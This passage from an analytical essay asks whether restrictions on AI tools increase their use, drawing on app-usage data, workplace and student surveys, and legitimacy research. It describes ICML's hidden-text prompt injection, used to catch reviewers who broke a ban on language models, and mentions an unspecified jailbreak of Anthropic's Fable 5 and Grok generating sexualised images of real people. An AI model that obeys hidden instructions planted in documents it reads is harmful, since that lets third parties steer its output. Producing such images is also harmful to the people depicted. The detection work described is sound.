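The remaining explanations are publicity, sympathy and protest. KQ2 reports that Google searches for "Anthropic" reached their highest level since the company's founding. According to Lee's figures, ChatGPT's phone audience was still about 60 times as large as Claude's, so many people had never tried Claude and might do so after seeing it in the news. Others wanted to support a company they thought had behaved well.

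Many people were also angry with OpenAI over its own Pentagon deal. On Saturday, ChatGPT's US uninstalls rose by 295% and its one-star reviews by 775%. People who moved to Claude that weekend to punish OpenAI were boycotting a company rather than defying the government's order. The timing helps a little to separate the two. OpenAI announced its deal too late on Friday to explain much of that day's rise in Claude downloads, but the deal could explain a large part of Saturday's. But Friday's rise also covers the hours before Trump's order, when Amodei's statement was already in the news.

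Claude's use kept growing, whereas it should have fallen back within weeks if most of the newcomers had installed it only as a gesture. By Apptopia's estimates, Claude's share of daily US chatbot users on phones rose from 1.5% in January to nearly 4% in February, 13.1% in April and about 17% by the time of the firm's June briefing. The number of paying consumers rose by about 75% between January and mid-May, according to card data in The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026), with gains continuing after a spike in March.

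None of these figures measures how many of the people who joined in the week of the order stayed. Many of them could have left while others, drawn by new products, replaced them. ChatGPT also retained its new sign-ups better than Claude did, according to Sensor Tower data cited by The Next Web.

The boycott of ChatGPT seems to have been weaker than the interest in Claude. Apptopia found that 65.8% of Claude's users in May also used ChatGPT, up from 58.3% in January. If Claude's new users had kept boycotting ChatGPT, that share should have fallen. Most ChatGPT users who installed Claude kept using ChatGPT. As a group, they spent only 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the 30 days after installing Claude, according to Apptopia's July briefing.

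### DeepSeek in South Korea

Use of DeepSeek in South Korea fell as officials and employers warned against it. The chatbot had become a sensation there in late January 2025. On 4 February the interior ministry asked central ministries and 17 regional governments to be careful with generative AI, as more government departments and companies blocked DeepSeek. DeepSeek's apps were removed from the Korean app stores on the evening of Saturday 15 February, and a privacy official advised existing users to delete the app or stop entering personal information, according to PBS NewsHour's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025).

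Korea Economic Daily's *Privacy Concerns"... China's DeepSeek Usage Plummets Amid Warnings* gives daily estimates from IGAWorks, a Korean firm that measures app use:

| | 28 January | 29 January | 30 January | 4 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, daily users | 191,556 | 132,781 | 96,751 | 74,688 |
| DeepSeek, new installs | 171,257 | 67,664 | – | 20,452 |
| ChatGPT, daily users | 605,574 | – | – | 739,957 |
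| ChatGPT, new installs | 30,971 | – | – | 26,985 |

About four-fifths of the 61% fall in DeepSeek's daily users had happened by 30 January, five days before the ministry's notice. Most of the official warnings and workplace blocks came too late to have caused that part of the fall. The newspaper attributes the fall to security fears, and privacy worries may have contributed, since they were already in the news by 30 January.

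The end of a fad is a better explanation. On 28 January, during the Lunar New Year holiday, new installs of DeepSeek equalled 89% of the day's users. If everyone who installed the app opened it the same day, there were about 20,000 returning users on 28 January, 65,000 on 29 January and 54,000 on 4 February. The number of returning users seems to have risen and then slipped a little, while the crowd of first-time users disappeared. At most, the warnings could explain the slip and some of the later decline in installs.

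Daily install figures show no sign that the warnings attracted new users. Installs fell every day from 1 to 4 February, and on the day of the ministry's notice they were 12% lower than the day before. Such a steep decline could hide a few new users drawn by the warnings, but not a large number. The figures end on 4 February, so they don't show how people reacted when the apps were removed from the stores.

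ChatGPT gained about 134,000 daily users between 28 January and 4 February, while DeepSeek lost 117,000. Some people may have switched from DeepSeek to ChatGPT, but 28 January was a public holiday and 4 February an ordinary Tuesday, so some of the gain may be people returning to work. ChatGPT also grew despite being named alongside DeepSeek in the ministry's notice. This isn't evidence of defiance, because ChatGPT was growing before the notice and its new installs fell slightly over the week.

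The Asia Business Daily's *Untrustworthy DeepSeek" Ban Spreads... "Trust Only ChatGPT" Gains Reflective Benefits* argues that the suspension of DeepSeek downloads sped up ChatGPT's growth. It cites a rise in ChatGPT's daily users from 760,766 on 16 February to 829,459 on the 17th and 855,979 on the 18th. But the 16th was a Sunday, and people may use a chatbot more on working days. Comparing Tuesdays avoids this problem. ChatGPT's daily users rose by 22% between 28 January and 4 February, but by only 16% over the two weeks to 18 February. By this measure its growth slowed, though 28 January fell in a holiday, which exaggerates the first figure. Some DeepSeek users probably did move to ChatGPT, but these totals cannot show how many.

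### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, so nobody could defy the order of 12 June 2026 by continuing to use them. According to the company's notice, reproduced in Willison (2026), the US Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day. The question for these 18 days is therefore whether people switched to other models, particularly open-weight ones.

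Some software developers became more interested in open models. In Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, Haitham Mengad, co-founder of a music start-up, called the episode "a powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative. Oren Michels, who runs another AI company, complained that products became less reliable if they depended on one model that could vanish. Both men wanted tools that would stay available, and neither describes wanting Fable 5 more because the government had restricted it.

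The best traffic figures come from OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to hundreds of different models. It measures use in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. *Quantitative Analysis*, an online study of the withdrawal, calculated each developer's weekly share. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, at the start of the second week:

| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
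|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| GLM | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Four other Chinese developers | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| Total traffic (trillions of tokens) | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |

The study concludes that GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, took most of the share that Anthropic lost. But on 16 June, four days after the withdrawal, Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the leading American models on several tests. According to the study, it cost a tenth as much as Fable 5. Developers therefore had good reason to try GLM-5.2 whether or not Fable 5 was available. Because GLM-5.2 was available during the same weeks that Fable 5 was missing, the shares cannot separate the effect of the release from that of the withdrawal.

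Usage between the two events is a small piece of evidence, but it suggests that the withdrawal alone did not send people to GLM. Before the withdrawal, developers were sending about 63 billion tokens a day to the older model, GLM-5.1. (The zeros in the table apparently leave it out.) On Monday 15 June, after Fable 5 was withdrawn but before GLM-5.2 was announced, they sent 50 billion. Traffic to GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 together rose to 262 billion on the day of the announcement and 600 billion the day after. The withdrawal may still have made people readier to try GLM-5.2, since someone who had just lost one of the best models available would probably not want to replace it with an old one.

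The shares are also a misleading measure of Anthropic's losses. Total traffic was growing, so Anthropic's 17.6% in the last week of June was about 5.6 trillion tokens, up from about 4.6 trillion in the week before Fable 5's release. Many customers may have gone back to Anthropic's older models. The four other Chinese developers in the table lost 8.5 percentage points after the second week, more than GLM gained. Much of GLM's new traffic could have come from them, in which case the withdrawal had little to do with GLM's gain.

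Hürriyet Daily News reports a larger shift, with the combined OpenRouter share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI falling from 55% to 33% between January and June. But their shares already added up to 33% in the first week of June, so the whole decline seems to have come before the withdrawal.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch between models. A company with a direct contract with Anthropic would not appear in these figures.

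If losing Fable 5 had made people want it more, use of Claude could still have risen when the model returned. The Next Web suggested in late June that the clash was helping Claude with consumers, but its card data stop in mid-May, before Fable 5 was released. AppMagic, another app-analytics firm, estimated that Claude had 16.6 million mobile downloads in July, 3.5% fewer than in June, while its mobile revenue grew by 8.8%. 凤凰网's *Claude移动端7月收入9720万美元，同比增幅近1200%* (2026), which carried these estimates, notes that downloads have also fallen and revenue risen across the ten largest AI apps since January. There was no rush of new users like the one in March. This is a weak test because Fable 5 came back with tighter usage limits, according to *Quantitative Analysis*, and these would have put some people off.

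### OpenClaw in China

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that runs on a user's own computer and turns an AI model into an agent able to read email, manage files and make bookings. By early March 2026 it had become a craze in China. *'Raise a lobster'* (Gordon, 2026) describes nearly 1,000 people queuing outside the headquarters of the technology company Tencent to have engineers install it on their laptops. Freelance engineers charged 500 yuan ($72) to install it at a customer's home or office.

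On 11 March, Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies had been warned not to install OpenClaw on work devices because of security risks. Chinese regulators also published guidelines for using it safely. The restrictions covered state employees' work computers, and the public could still use the program.

It is unclear whether installations then rose or fell, though interest did not collapse. People queued for help with OpenClaw at Baidu's Beijing headquarters on the day of Bloomberg's report, and the AI company SenseTime added it to an office assistant the next day. On 20 March, Caixin's *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (2026) still described a surge in popularity. But neither Caixin nor Gordon gives installation counts from before and after the warnings. Engineers were also charging to remove the program, which suggests that some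 people changed their minds, though not how many.

Even a sharp rise in use would be hard to attribute to the warnings. During the craze, one district of Shenzhen was offering one-person companies grants of up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million), and China's largest cloud providers were competing to make the program easier to install. Someone who installed it in mid-March was therefore responding to official encouragement at least as much as defying official advice.

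Timing also makes it hard to judge the effect of many AI warnings from usage figures. Officials had little reason to warn about OpenClaw until large numbers of people were installing it. If authorities tend to issue warnings while a product is spreading fast, use will often rise after a warning even if the warning has no effect or slows the growth. The warnings about DeepSeek, by contrast, came after the peak of a fad, so the decline that followed made them look more effective than they probably were.

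Installations of OpenClaw are also difficult to count because the program is open. People can copy it without using an app store, and Chinese companies released many of their own versions under other names. The most useful comparison would be between state employees and similar workers at private companies, on both home and work computers. If state employees installed OpenClaw at home more often after the warning than private employees did, that would be evidence of defiance.

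### Grok in Southeast Asia

In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered they could get Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. On 10 January 2026, Indonesia became the first country to announce a block on the chatbot (Ang, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI*). Malaysia followed on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January.

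These blocks applied to the general public but were short. The Philippines lifted its ban after five days, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block*. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) reports that Malaysia's block lasted nearly two weeks and Indonesia's about three. Surfshark describes the blocks as lasting several weeks, which fits only Indonesia's.

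Grok became more popular in Singapore, which had not blocked it. The Star's *Singapore users flocking to Elon Musk’s Grok despite deepfake controversy* (2026) reports that the app was among Google's ten most popular free apps in Singapore for most of January. On Apple's chart, it had stayed in the top 25 since early January, after ranking between about 100th and 130th in October. People in Singapore could easily have read about the bans in neighbouring countries, so it might appear that those bans drew attention to Grok and made it more popular in Singapore.

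But Grok's rise began before the blocks and was not limited to Singapore. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Grok's worldwide daily downloads rose from around 500,000 in late December to nearly 1 million in early January. The increase coincided with the first news that Grok would undress people in photographs. According to Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month* (2026), Grok had about 7 million downloads from Apple's store in January and entered the worldwide top ten for the first time. In Singapore, the app had already reached Google's top ten in late November, before the scandal and the bans.

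The scandal could have raised use without any defiance. People learned from news reports that Grok would make images that most other chatbots refused to make, so the coverage advertised Grok to the readers who wanted such images. Others may have downloaded the app out of curiosity.

A product change may also have boosted the app. On 15 January, X announced that it had stopped Grok's account on the social network from editing images of real people, but the feature remained on the separate Grok app and website. Anyone in Singapore who had been using it on X then had a reason to install the app, which would raise the app's rank without increasing the total number of Grok users.

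These sources don't include the most important figures, those for Grok use in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines during and after the blocks. Without those figures, the growth in Singapore cannot show that the blocks failed. If anything, Singapore roughly indicates what might have happened in the other countries without a block, in which case the blocks may have prevented growth as well as existing use.

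Grok's growth also did not last in the United States, where its daily phone users fell by 28.2% between April and early summer, according to Apptopia's July briefing. The drop came months after the blocks and may have been unrelated to the scandal.

### Which of the five cases show defiance

| Case | Who lost access | What happened to use | Main rival explanations | Evidence of defiance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
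| Claude, February–March 2026 | Federal agencies, over six months, and some military contractors | US downloads doubled in two days, and growth continued | Advertising, new products, boycott of ChatGPT | Some, but of unknown size |
| DeepSeek in South Korea, January–February 2025 | Staff whose employers blocked it, then people who had not yet downloaded it | Daily users fell 61% in a week | End of a fad | None |
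| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Everyone | No use was possible, while GLM-5.2 gained traffic | Release of GLM-5.2 | None possible during the withdrawal |
| OpenClaw in China, March 2026 | State employees, on work devices | Interest continued, but without installation counts | Existing craze, subsidies, easier installation | Unclear |
| Grok, January 2026 | The public in three countries, for between five days and about three weeks | Rank rose in Singapore, and worldwide downloads nearly doubled before the blocks | Demand for the image feature | None |

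Only the Claude case gives reasonable evidence of defiant adoption. The jump in downloads coincided with the peak of the dispute, and neither advertising nor general growth explains its speed. Most of the new users had lost nothing in the dispute, so attention and protest are more likely explanations than reactance.

The order could even have raised total use of Claude. Suppose that it prompted 5% of the roughly 7 million sign-ups in the following week, and that 16% of those people were still using Claude after fourteen days, the average that Sensor Tower found for US users of three leading chatbots. The order would then have added about 56,000 lasting users:

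$$7{,}000{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.16 = 56{,}000$$

Whether that outweighs the loss depends on how many federal employees and contractors stopped using Claude and how heavily they had used it. A backfire is more plausible here than in the other cases because, as with the American book bans, the order stopped relatively few people and millions heard about it.

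## Surveys and audits of AI bans at work, in education and in peer review

Researchers can survey people about whether they use chatbots against the rules of their employer or school, or audit their work for signs of AI. Download and traffic figures can't show this kind of rule-breaking. Most of the surveys count people who break rules but don't measure whether a rule led anyone to use AI.

### Rule-breaking at work

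The most widely cited figures come from *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, a consulting firm that sells advice on AI. The researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). More than 32,000 of them were workers, according to the school's *Media and Events* page. The researchers asked employees who used AI how often they had "used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines" at work. Thirteen per cent said rarely and 31% said sometimes or more often, so 44% admitted having done so.

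Someone can break an AI policy without using a banned tool, for example by pasting customer records into a permitted chatbot. Of these employees, 48% said they had uploaded company information to public AI tools.

The study also compares employers, in a way that seems to suggest that bans backfire. Among AI users whose organisation had banned generative AI, 67% reported behaviour of this kind, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. University of Melbourne and KPMG conclude that outright bans may be ineffective. But these are percentages of users, so they leave out everyone who obeyed the ban by not using AI. A ban also turns ordinary use into a violation, while an employee without a policy has little to violate. This example applies the survey's percentages to two firms with invented numbers of users:

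| | Firm with no policy | Firm with a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| AI users | 600 | 200 |
| Share of users who report rule-breaking | 33% | 67% |
| Rule-breakers | 198 | 134 |

The firm with the ban has twice the rate of rule-breaking among users, but a third as many users and fewer rule-breakers.

Rules keep some people from using AI. Of the 27% of employees who never used it at work, 14% said one reason was that AI tools were not approved or allowed. That is about 4% of all employees. In the same survey, only 6% said their organisation had banned generative AI. These two figures can't be used to calculate a compliance rate, because a tool can be unapproved without being banned and people could choose several reasons.

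### Unapproved tools and missing rules

Many workers who use AI without approval do not face a ban. Most companies still lacked an official AI policy in the third quarter of 2026, according to a survey by the broadcaster CNBC and SurveyMonkey (2026). In the Melbourne study, 56% of employees who used AI had done so without knowing whether it was allowed.

Smaller commercial surveys support the same conclusion. Resume Now, a careers website, surveyed 1,020 employees in May 2026 and found that 76% had used AI tools they had found themselves. But 41% said their employer had given them no tools, training or guidance, according to HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*. In an August 2025 survey of 1,003 US workers by Cybernews, an online security website, 59% said they used tools their employer hadn't approved. MarketingProfs reports that 57% said their direct manager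 knew about this and supported it, and that executives and senior managers were the most likely to use such tools. Executives who don't wait for the IT department's approval are probably in a hurry, and they may well be the people who would impose a ban.

Some people might still use a chatbot because their employer forbids it, but these surveys can't identify them. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of eleven teams in a software organisation, acknowledges that its question about AI policy offered the answer "Yes, and follows it" but no option for respondents who knew the policy and ignored it.

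### Danish workplaces with and without bans

A better approach is to survey both users and non-users of AI and compare how many people use it under different policies. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) did this in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* with Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office. In late 2024 they surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations well suited to chatbots, such as accounting, teaching and software development. The project received funding from the University of Chicago's Center for Applied Artificial Intelligence and Polsky Center.

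About 6% of the workers said their employer prohibited chatbots, and 43% said their employer encouraged them. Encouragement was associated with much higher use:

| What the employer did | Ever used a chatbot at work | Used one daily |
|---|---|---|
| No encouragement, company chatbot or training | 41% | 7% |
| Encouragement only | 76% | 18% |
| All three | 93% | 28% |

The first row mixes employers who banned chatbots with those who allowed them or had no policy. Where employers banned them, the share of workers who had used one was roughly a third of the baseline rate. That share includes anyone who took up a chatbot in defiance of the ban, so the lower rate is evidence against a backfire as well as evidence that many people comply. The result fits an earlier round of the survey, from 2023, in which Humlum and Vestergaard found that employers' restrictions often held back workers who saw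 a use for ChatGPT (*The Unequal Adoption of ChatGPT Exacerbates Existing Inequalities among Workers*, 2024).

Bans were more persistent in jobs that involve sensitive data, such as financial advice, or that demand factual accuracy, such as law. The researchers compared workers within the same occupation, which removes some of the bias this could cause. They also found that a firm's age, size, productivity and ownership explained very little about whether it encouraged chatbots, so otherwise similar firms often had different policies. Still, a firm that bans chatbots may employ people who were already less interested in them.

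Dishonest answers are a bigger worry. If everyone else answered truthfully, workers under a ban would have to hide about two-thirds of their use for the ban to have had no real effect. This is possible, because in the experiment with online workers described earlier, a direct request not to use AI reduced admitted use far more than detected use. But those workers were answering the researchers who had made the request and were paying them. The Danes, who were answering a survey from a statistics office, had less reason to lie.

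A hypothetical question in a US survey produced a similar figure. The accounting and advisory firm EisnerAmper surveyed full-time desk workers who had degrees and already used AI for work, and 28% said they would use it at work even if it were banned (Security Magazine, *28% of Employees Would Use AI at Work Even if Banned*, 2025). Because everyone in the sample already used AI, the survey could not show whether a ban would lead non-users to start.

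### Students

Students admit to more rule-breaking than employees do. In the Melbourne study, 59% of students said they had used AI in ways that broke their school's or university's policies. About one in five said their institution had a policy banning generative AI, and a quarter didn't know whether it had any policy on it. Half worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI, which gives them a practical reason to break a rule.

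Outright bans now seem uncommon in education. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and dropped the ban within months. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) examined 55 education policy documents and found that only 4 prohibited AI by default. Another 24 permitted it with limits, and 14 left the decision to individual staff or programmes. Of the 23 documents that mentioned AI-text detectors, 16 avoided or banned them and one required them.

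*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) asked students at Middlebury College, a selective American college, how likely they would be to use AI under different policies:

| Policy | Likely or extremely likely to use AI |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted use | 52.5% |
| No explicit policy | 42.2% |
| Use allowed with citation | 40.9% |
| Ban | 13.4% |

By these answers, a ban would cut use by about three-quarters compared with unrestricted use. Another 72.9% said they would be unlikely or extremely unlikely to use AI under a ban. Some students complained that a ban puts those who obey it at a disadvantage to those who secretly use AI.

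Every student answered for every policy, so a survey like this could directly count defiers, the students who said they were unlikely to use AI if it was unrestricted but likely to if it was banned. Usage records cannot do this. The overall percentages show only that at most 13.4% of students were defiers, because that is the share who said they were likely to use AI under a ban. Most of those students would probably use it under any policy.

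Students asked about several policies in a row may exaggerate the contrast between them. To avoid this, Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?*, gave each student they surveyed at a Norwegian business school a single policy at random. Banning AI reduced use in these hypothetical situations by about 29 percentage points, compared with 39 in the Middlebury estimate. Both figures rest on what students said they would do, and a student facing a deadline may behave differently. But a forbidden-fruit effect should appear most easily in stated intentions, and both studies found a large effect in the opposite direction.

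### Checking answers against chat logs

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, show how far people's answers can differ from their behaviour. In July 2026 they directly asked 504 people who take part in paid online research through the platform Prolific whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study, and 11% said yes.

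Another 1,996 workers took part in a "list experiment", which lets people reveal something without admitting it. Each person reads a list of statements and reports only how many are true. Some lists include the sensitive statement and others don't. If people count an average of 1.50 true statements without it and 1.64 with it, about 14% of them have done the sensitive thing. The two averages are invented, but 14% was the actual result. The difference from 11% was small enough to be chance, so the extra privacy did not clearly make people more forthcoming.

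Chat logs gave a much higher figure. Among 408 weekly ChatGPT users who donated their chat histories and their Prolific records, 68% had used ChatGPT on at least one study. About 63% of the workers in the survey also used ChatGPT weekly. If they behaved like the donors, then at least

$$0.63 \times 0.68 \approx 43\%$$

of everyone surveyed had used AI on a study, about three times the share in the list experiment. Some may have lied, but others may simply have forgotten one quick question to a chatbot two years earlier. Errors in classifying the chats could also inflate the 68%. The donors had submitted an average of about 1,750 studies each, and a single mistake among them is enough to label someone an AI user.

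ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of the 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Asking people whether they have ever broken a rule can therefore make rare lapses look routine. The 44% in the Melbourne study may partly reflect this, since it includes people who said "rarely".

Sehgal and colleagues usually did not know whether a study had allowed AI, so most of this use may not have broken any rules. In 60 submissions with a payment decision, the chats contained instructions that prohibited AI, and researchers paid for all 60. Workers therefore risked little by ignoring the instructions, and the few who did were probably trying to save effort.

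### Reviewers who had agreed not to use AI

Peer review is a rare case where people chose a ban for themselves. Academic conferences ask researchers to review one another's papers, and reviewers can save a lot of time by having a language model do it. In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of these models. That year, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set up one policy that prohibited language models entirely and another that let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish reviews. ICML imposed the ban only on reviewers who had asked for it or said they would accept either policy.

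The organisers then checked who kept to the ban. In each paper, they hid text that a language model could read but a person would not see. It contained instructions for the model to include in its review two phrases chosen at random from a list of 170,000. A person inspected every flagged review, and the organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000.

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that 506 reviewers broke ICML's ban in 795 reviews. Fifty-one of them used a language model in more than half of their reviews. ICML requires submitters to nominate a reviewer for each paper in return for having it reviewed, and it had warned that reviewers who failed in their duties might have all their own papers rejected. The conference rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of these reviewers.

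The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews under both policies. Agarwal and colleagues do not give the number written under the ban, so the share that complied depends on how large that group was. If half of all reviews fell under the ban, about 2% of them were flagged. The method also catches only careless violations, in which a reviewer gives the paper to a language model and copies the result. The last column below shows how many reviews would have complied if it caught only one violation in five, an invented rate:

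| Share of all reviews under the ban | No violation detected | Complied, if one violation in five was caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 90% |
| 25% | 96% | 80% |
| 10% | 90% | 50% |

Most reviewers seem to have obeyed the ban, unless it covered only a small minority of reviews. But they had chosen or accepted the rule, so they were probably more willing to follow it than employees whose company imposes a ban.

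Those who broke the ban were unlikely to be acting out of defiance, since anyone who strongly preferred the other policy could have had it. The detection method was also publicly known for almost the whole review period, so the people it caught were more likely careless or short of time than determined to resist.

ICML may already have the data to test whether its ban increased the use of language models, because it put hidden instructions in every paper. Some reviewers had said they would accept either policy, and presumably some of them ended up under each. If the hidden phrases appeared more often in these reviewers' reviews under the ban than under the permissive policy, the ban would have increased use. This assumes that the two groups were otherwise similar and that the permissive policy allowed the kind of use the phrases reveal.

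## Whether people comply more with limits they think legitimate

Most of the ICML reviewers seem to have kept to a ban that they had chosen or accepted. People might likewise obey other AI restrictions more readily if they thought them legitimate, meaning that they believed the rule-maker was entitled to decide. Whether the rule-maker really is entitled to decide is a separate question of law and political philosophy. A popular government can exceed its powers, and a court can make a lawful ruling that hardly anyone accepts. How many people defy a ban depends directly on what they believe about the rule-maker, and those beliefs may be wrong.

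### Fair treatment and obedience

Much of the research on perceived legitimacy builds on *Why People Obey the Law*, a 1990 book by the psychologist Tom Tyler. He argued that people obey largely because they think they should, and that they judge an authority by how fairly it makes decisions, even unwelcome ones. He called this fairness procedural justice, and it has four parts. People want to give their side before a decision (voice). They want officials to go by the facts and apply the same rules to everyone (neutrality), treat them with dignity (respect), and sincerely try to do right by them (trustworthy motives). According to *Obeying the Law in America*, people who see an authority as legitimate follow its directives even if they don't expect to be caught. That would matter most for bans that are hard to enforce.

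Tyler's main evidence was a survey of 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984, about half of whom he interviewed again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering. People who felt more obliged to obey the law reported breaking it less, even after he allowed for how likely they thought they were to be caught. Whether they thought the act itself was wrong predicted their behaviour better still. Few people think using a chatbot is wrong in itself, so a ban may have to rely more on respect for whoever imposed it.

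Later studies have repeatedly found the same links. A meta-analysis of 64 studies found that perceived fairness, perceived legitimacy and compliance were positively correlated. In studies that followed people over time, fairness predicted legitimacy and legitimacy predicted compliance, but there was no reliable direct link between fairness and compliance. Tyler (2015) concludes that perceived legitimacy shapes compliance and cooperation at least as much as fear of punishment does. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, extend the theory to public health rules and warn that threats can undermine people's own commitment to a rule.

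None of this proves that fairer treatment causes people to obey. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, argue that people's views of the police come from a lifetime of family, community and cultural influences, so a few courteous encounters may change little. Trinkner (2019), in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, notes that the influence could also run the other way, since people who already respect the law may see its officers as fairer, and people who already obey may come to think well of both.

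An invented example shows how large a misleading correlation could be. A firm bans chatbots, and half of its 1,000 employees have little use for one anyway. In each half, people who think the ban fair are no more likely to obey it than people who think it unfair:

| | Employees | Think the ban fair | Obey it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little use for a chatbot | 500 | 80% | 95% |
| Strong use for a chatbot | 500 | 30% | 50% |

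Across the whole firm, 83% of those who think the ban is fair obey it, compared with 60% of those who think it is unfair. This gap comes entirely from how much people need a chatbot, so the firm would not increase obedience by explaining the ban better.

Experiments can avoid this problem, and some support Tyler. *Procedural justice theory and the black box of causality*, a thesis that draws on a randomised trial of policing in Scotland and several online experiments, concludes that procedural justice is central to how contact with the police affects people. However, a meta-analysis of police programmes found that they improved compliance, cooperation and people's opinion of how fairly the police behaved, but did not increase people's belief that the police were legitimate. Fair treatment may therefore work partly in another way, such as by prompting people to return a courtesy.

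Nagin and Telep especially doubt that police conduct affects compliance with laws against crimes such as theft and assault, because people have long respected those laws whatever the police do. That reason for doubt is weaker for AI. A ban on a chatbot is new and people have no settled view of it, so how a government introduces it could matter more to whether they comply.

No published study appears to have tested whether people are more likely to obey an AI restriction they think is fair. The ICML result can't settle this, because reviewers who disliked the ban could choose the other policy. A large employer could test it by introducing the same chatbot rule in two ways. Some departments, chosen at random, would get to comment on a draft and receive reasons for the final version, while the rest would receive only the rule. Since the rule would be identical, any difference in use would come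 from how it was introduced.

### Was the order against Fable 5 fair?

People on both sides had plenty to object to in the US government's order of 12 June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the events behind it. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to bypass its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. The formal letter came just after 5 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

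Accounts differ on whether Anthropic had a fair hearing. Anthropic said the letter "did not provide specific details" of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. A senior official quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports a claim that the company brushed off the government's concerns, and a denial from someone close to the company. The two sides clearly talked before the letter, so Anthropic had some voice, but it is hard to answer a charge properly in 90 minutes, especially without written evidence.

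Neutrality is a bigger problem for the government. Anthropic argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those models (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes the lack of a formal testing process and of an agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous. But two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which suggests that its concern was not only with Anthropic.

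People also disagree about the government's motives. It was still fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's "supply-chain risk" label, and Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. But David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, denied any connection with the earlier disputes. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his account, in which the administration acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Hegseth's remark gives the public a reason to doubt the security concern, but it does not show that the concern was false, because a government can have both a good reason and a grudge.

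There is a serious case for acting quickly and saying little. If a jailbreak really lets anyone use a model for cyberattacks, keeping the model online gives attackers more time, and a detailed public explanation could teach them the method. Sacks claimed that this one made a "cyber weapon" operable. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a further worry that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, although Anthropic said officials never raised this when discussing the jailbreak. Rozenshtein explains that export law lets the Commerce Department immediately impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, without the usual public consultation. Consultation can take months, which would be too slow in an emergency.

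These arguments justify keeping a particular flaw secret while it is dangerous, but they are a weaker justification for keeping the rules secret. In early August the administration completed a "voluntary framework" for reviewing the most capable models before release, but has not published it. Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework is voluntary in name only, since companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. He accepts that the June order may have been legitimate, but objects that a president could favour one company, or give one political party early access to a powerful model, without anyone outside knowing. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in Lawfare in October, adds that it is unclear which models the framework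 covers and even who has been allowed to see it.

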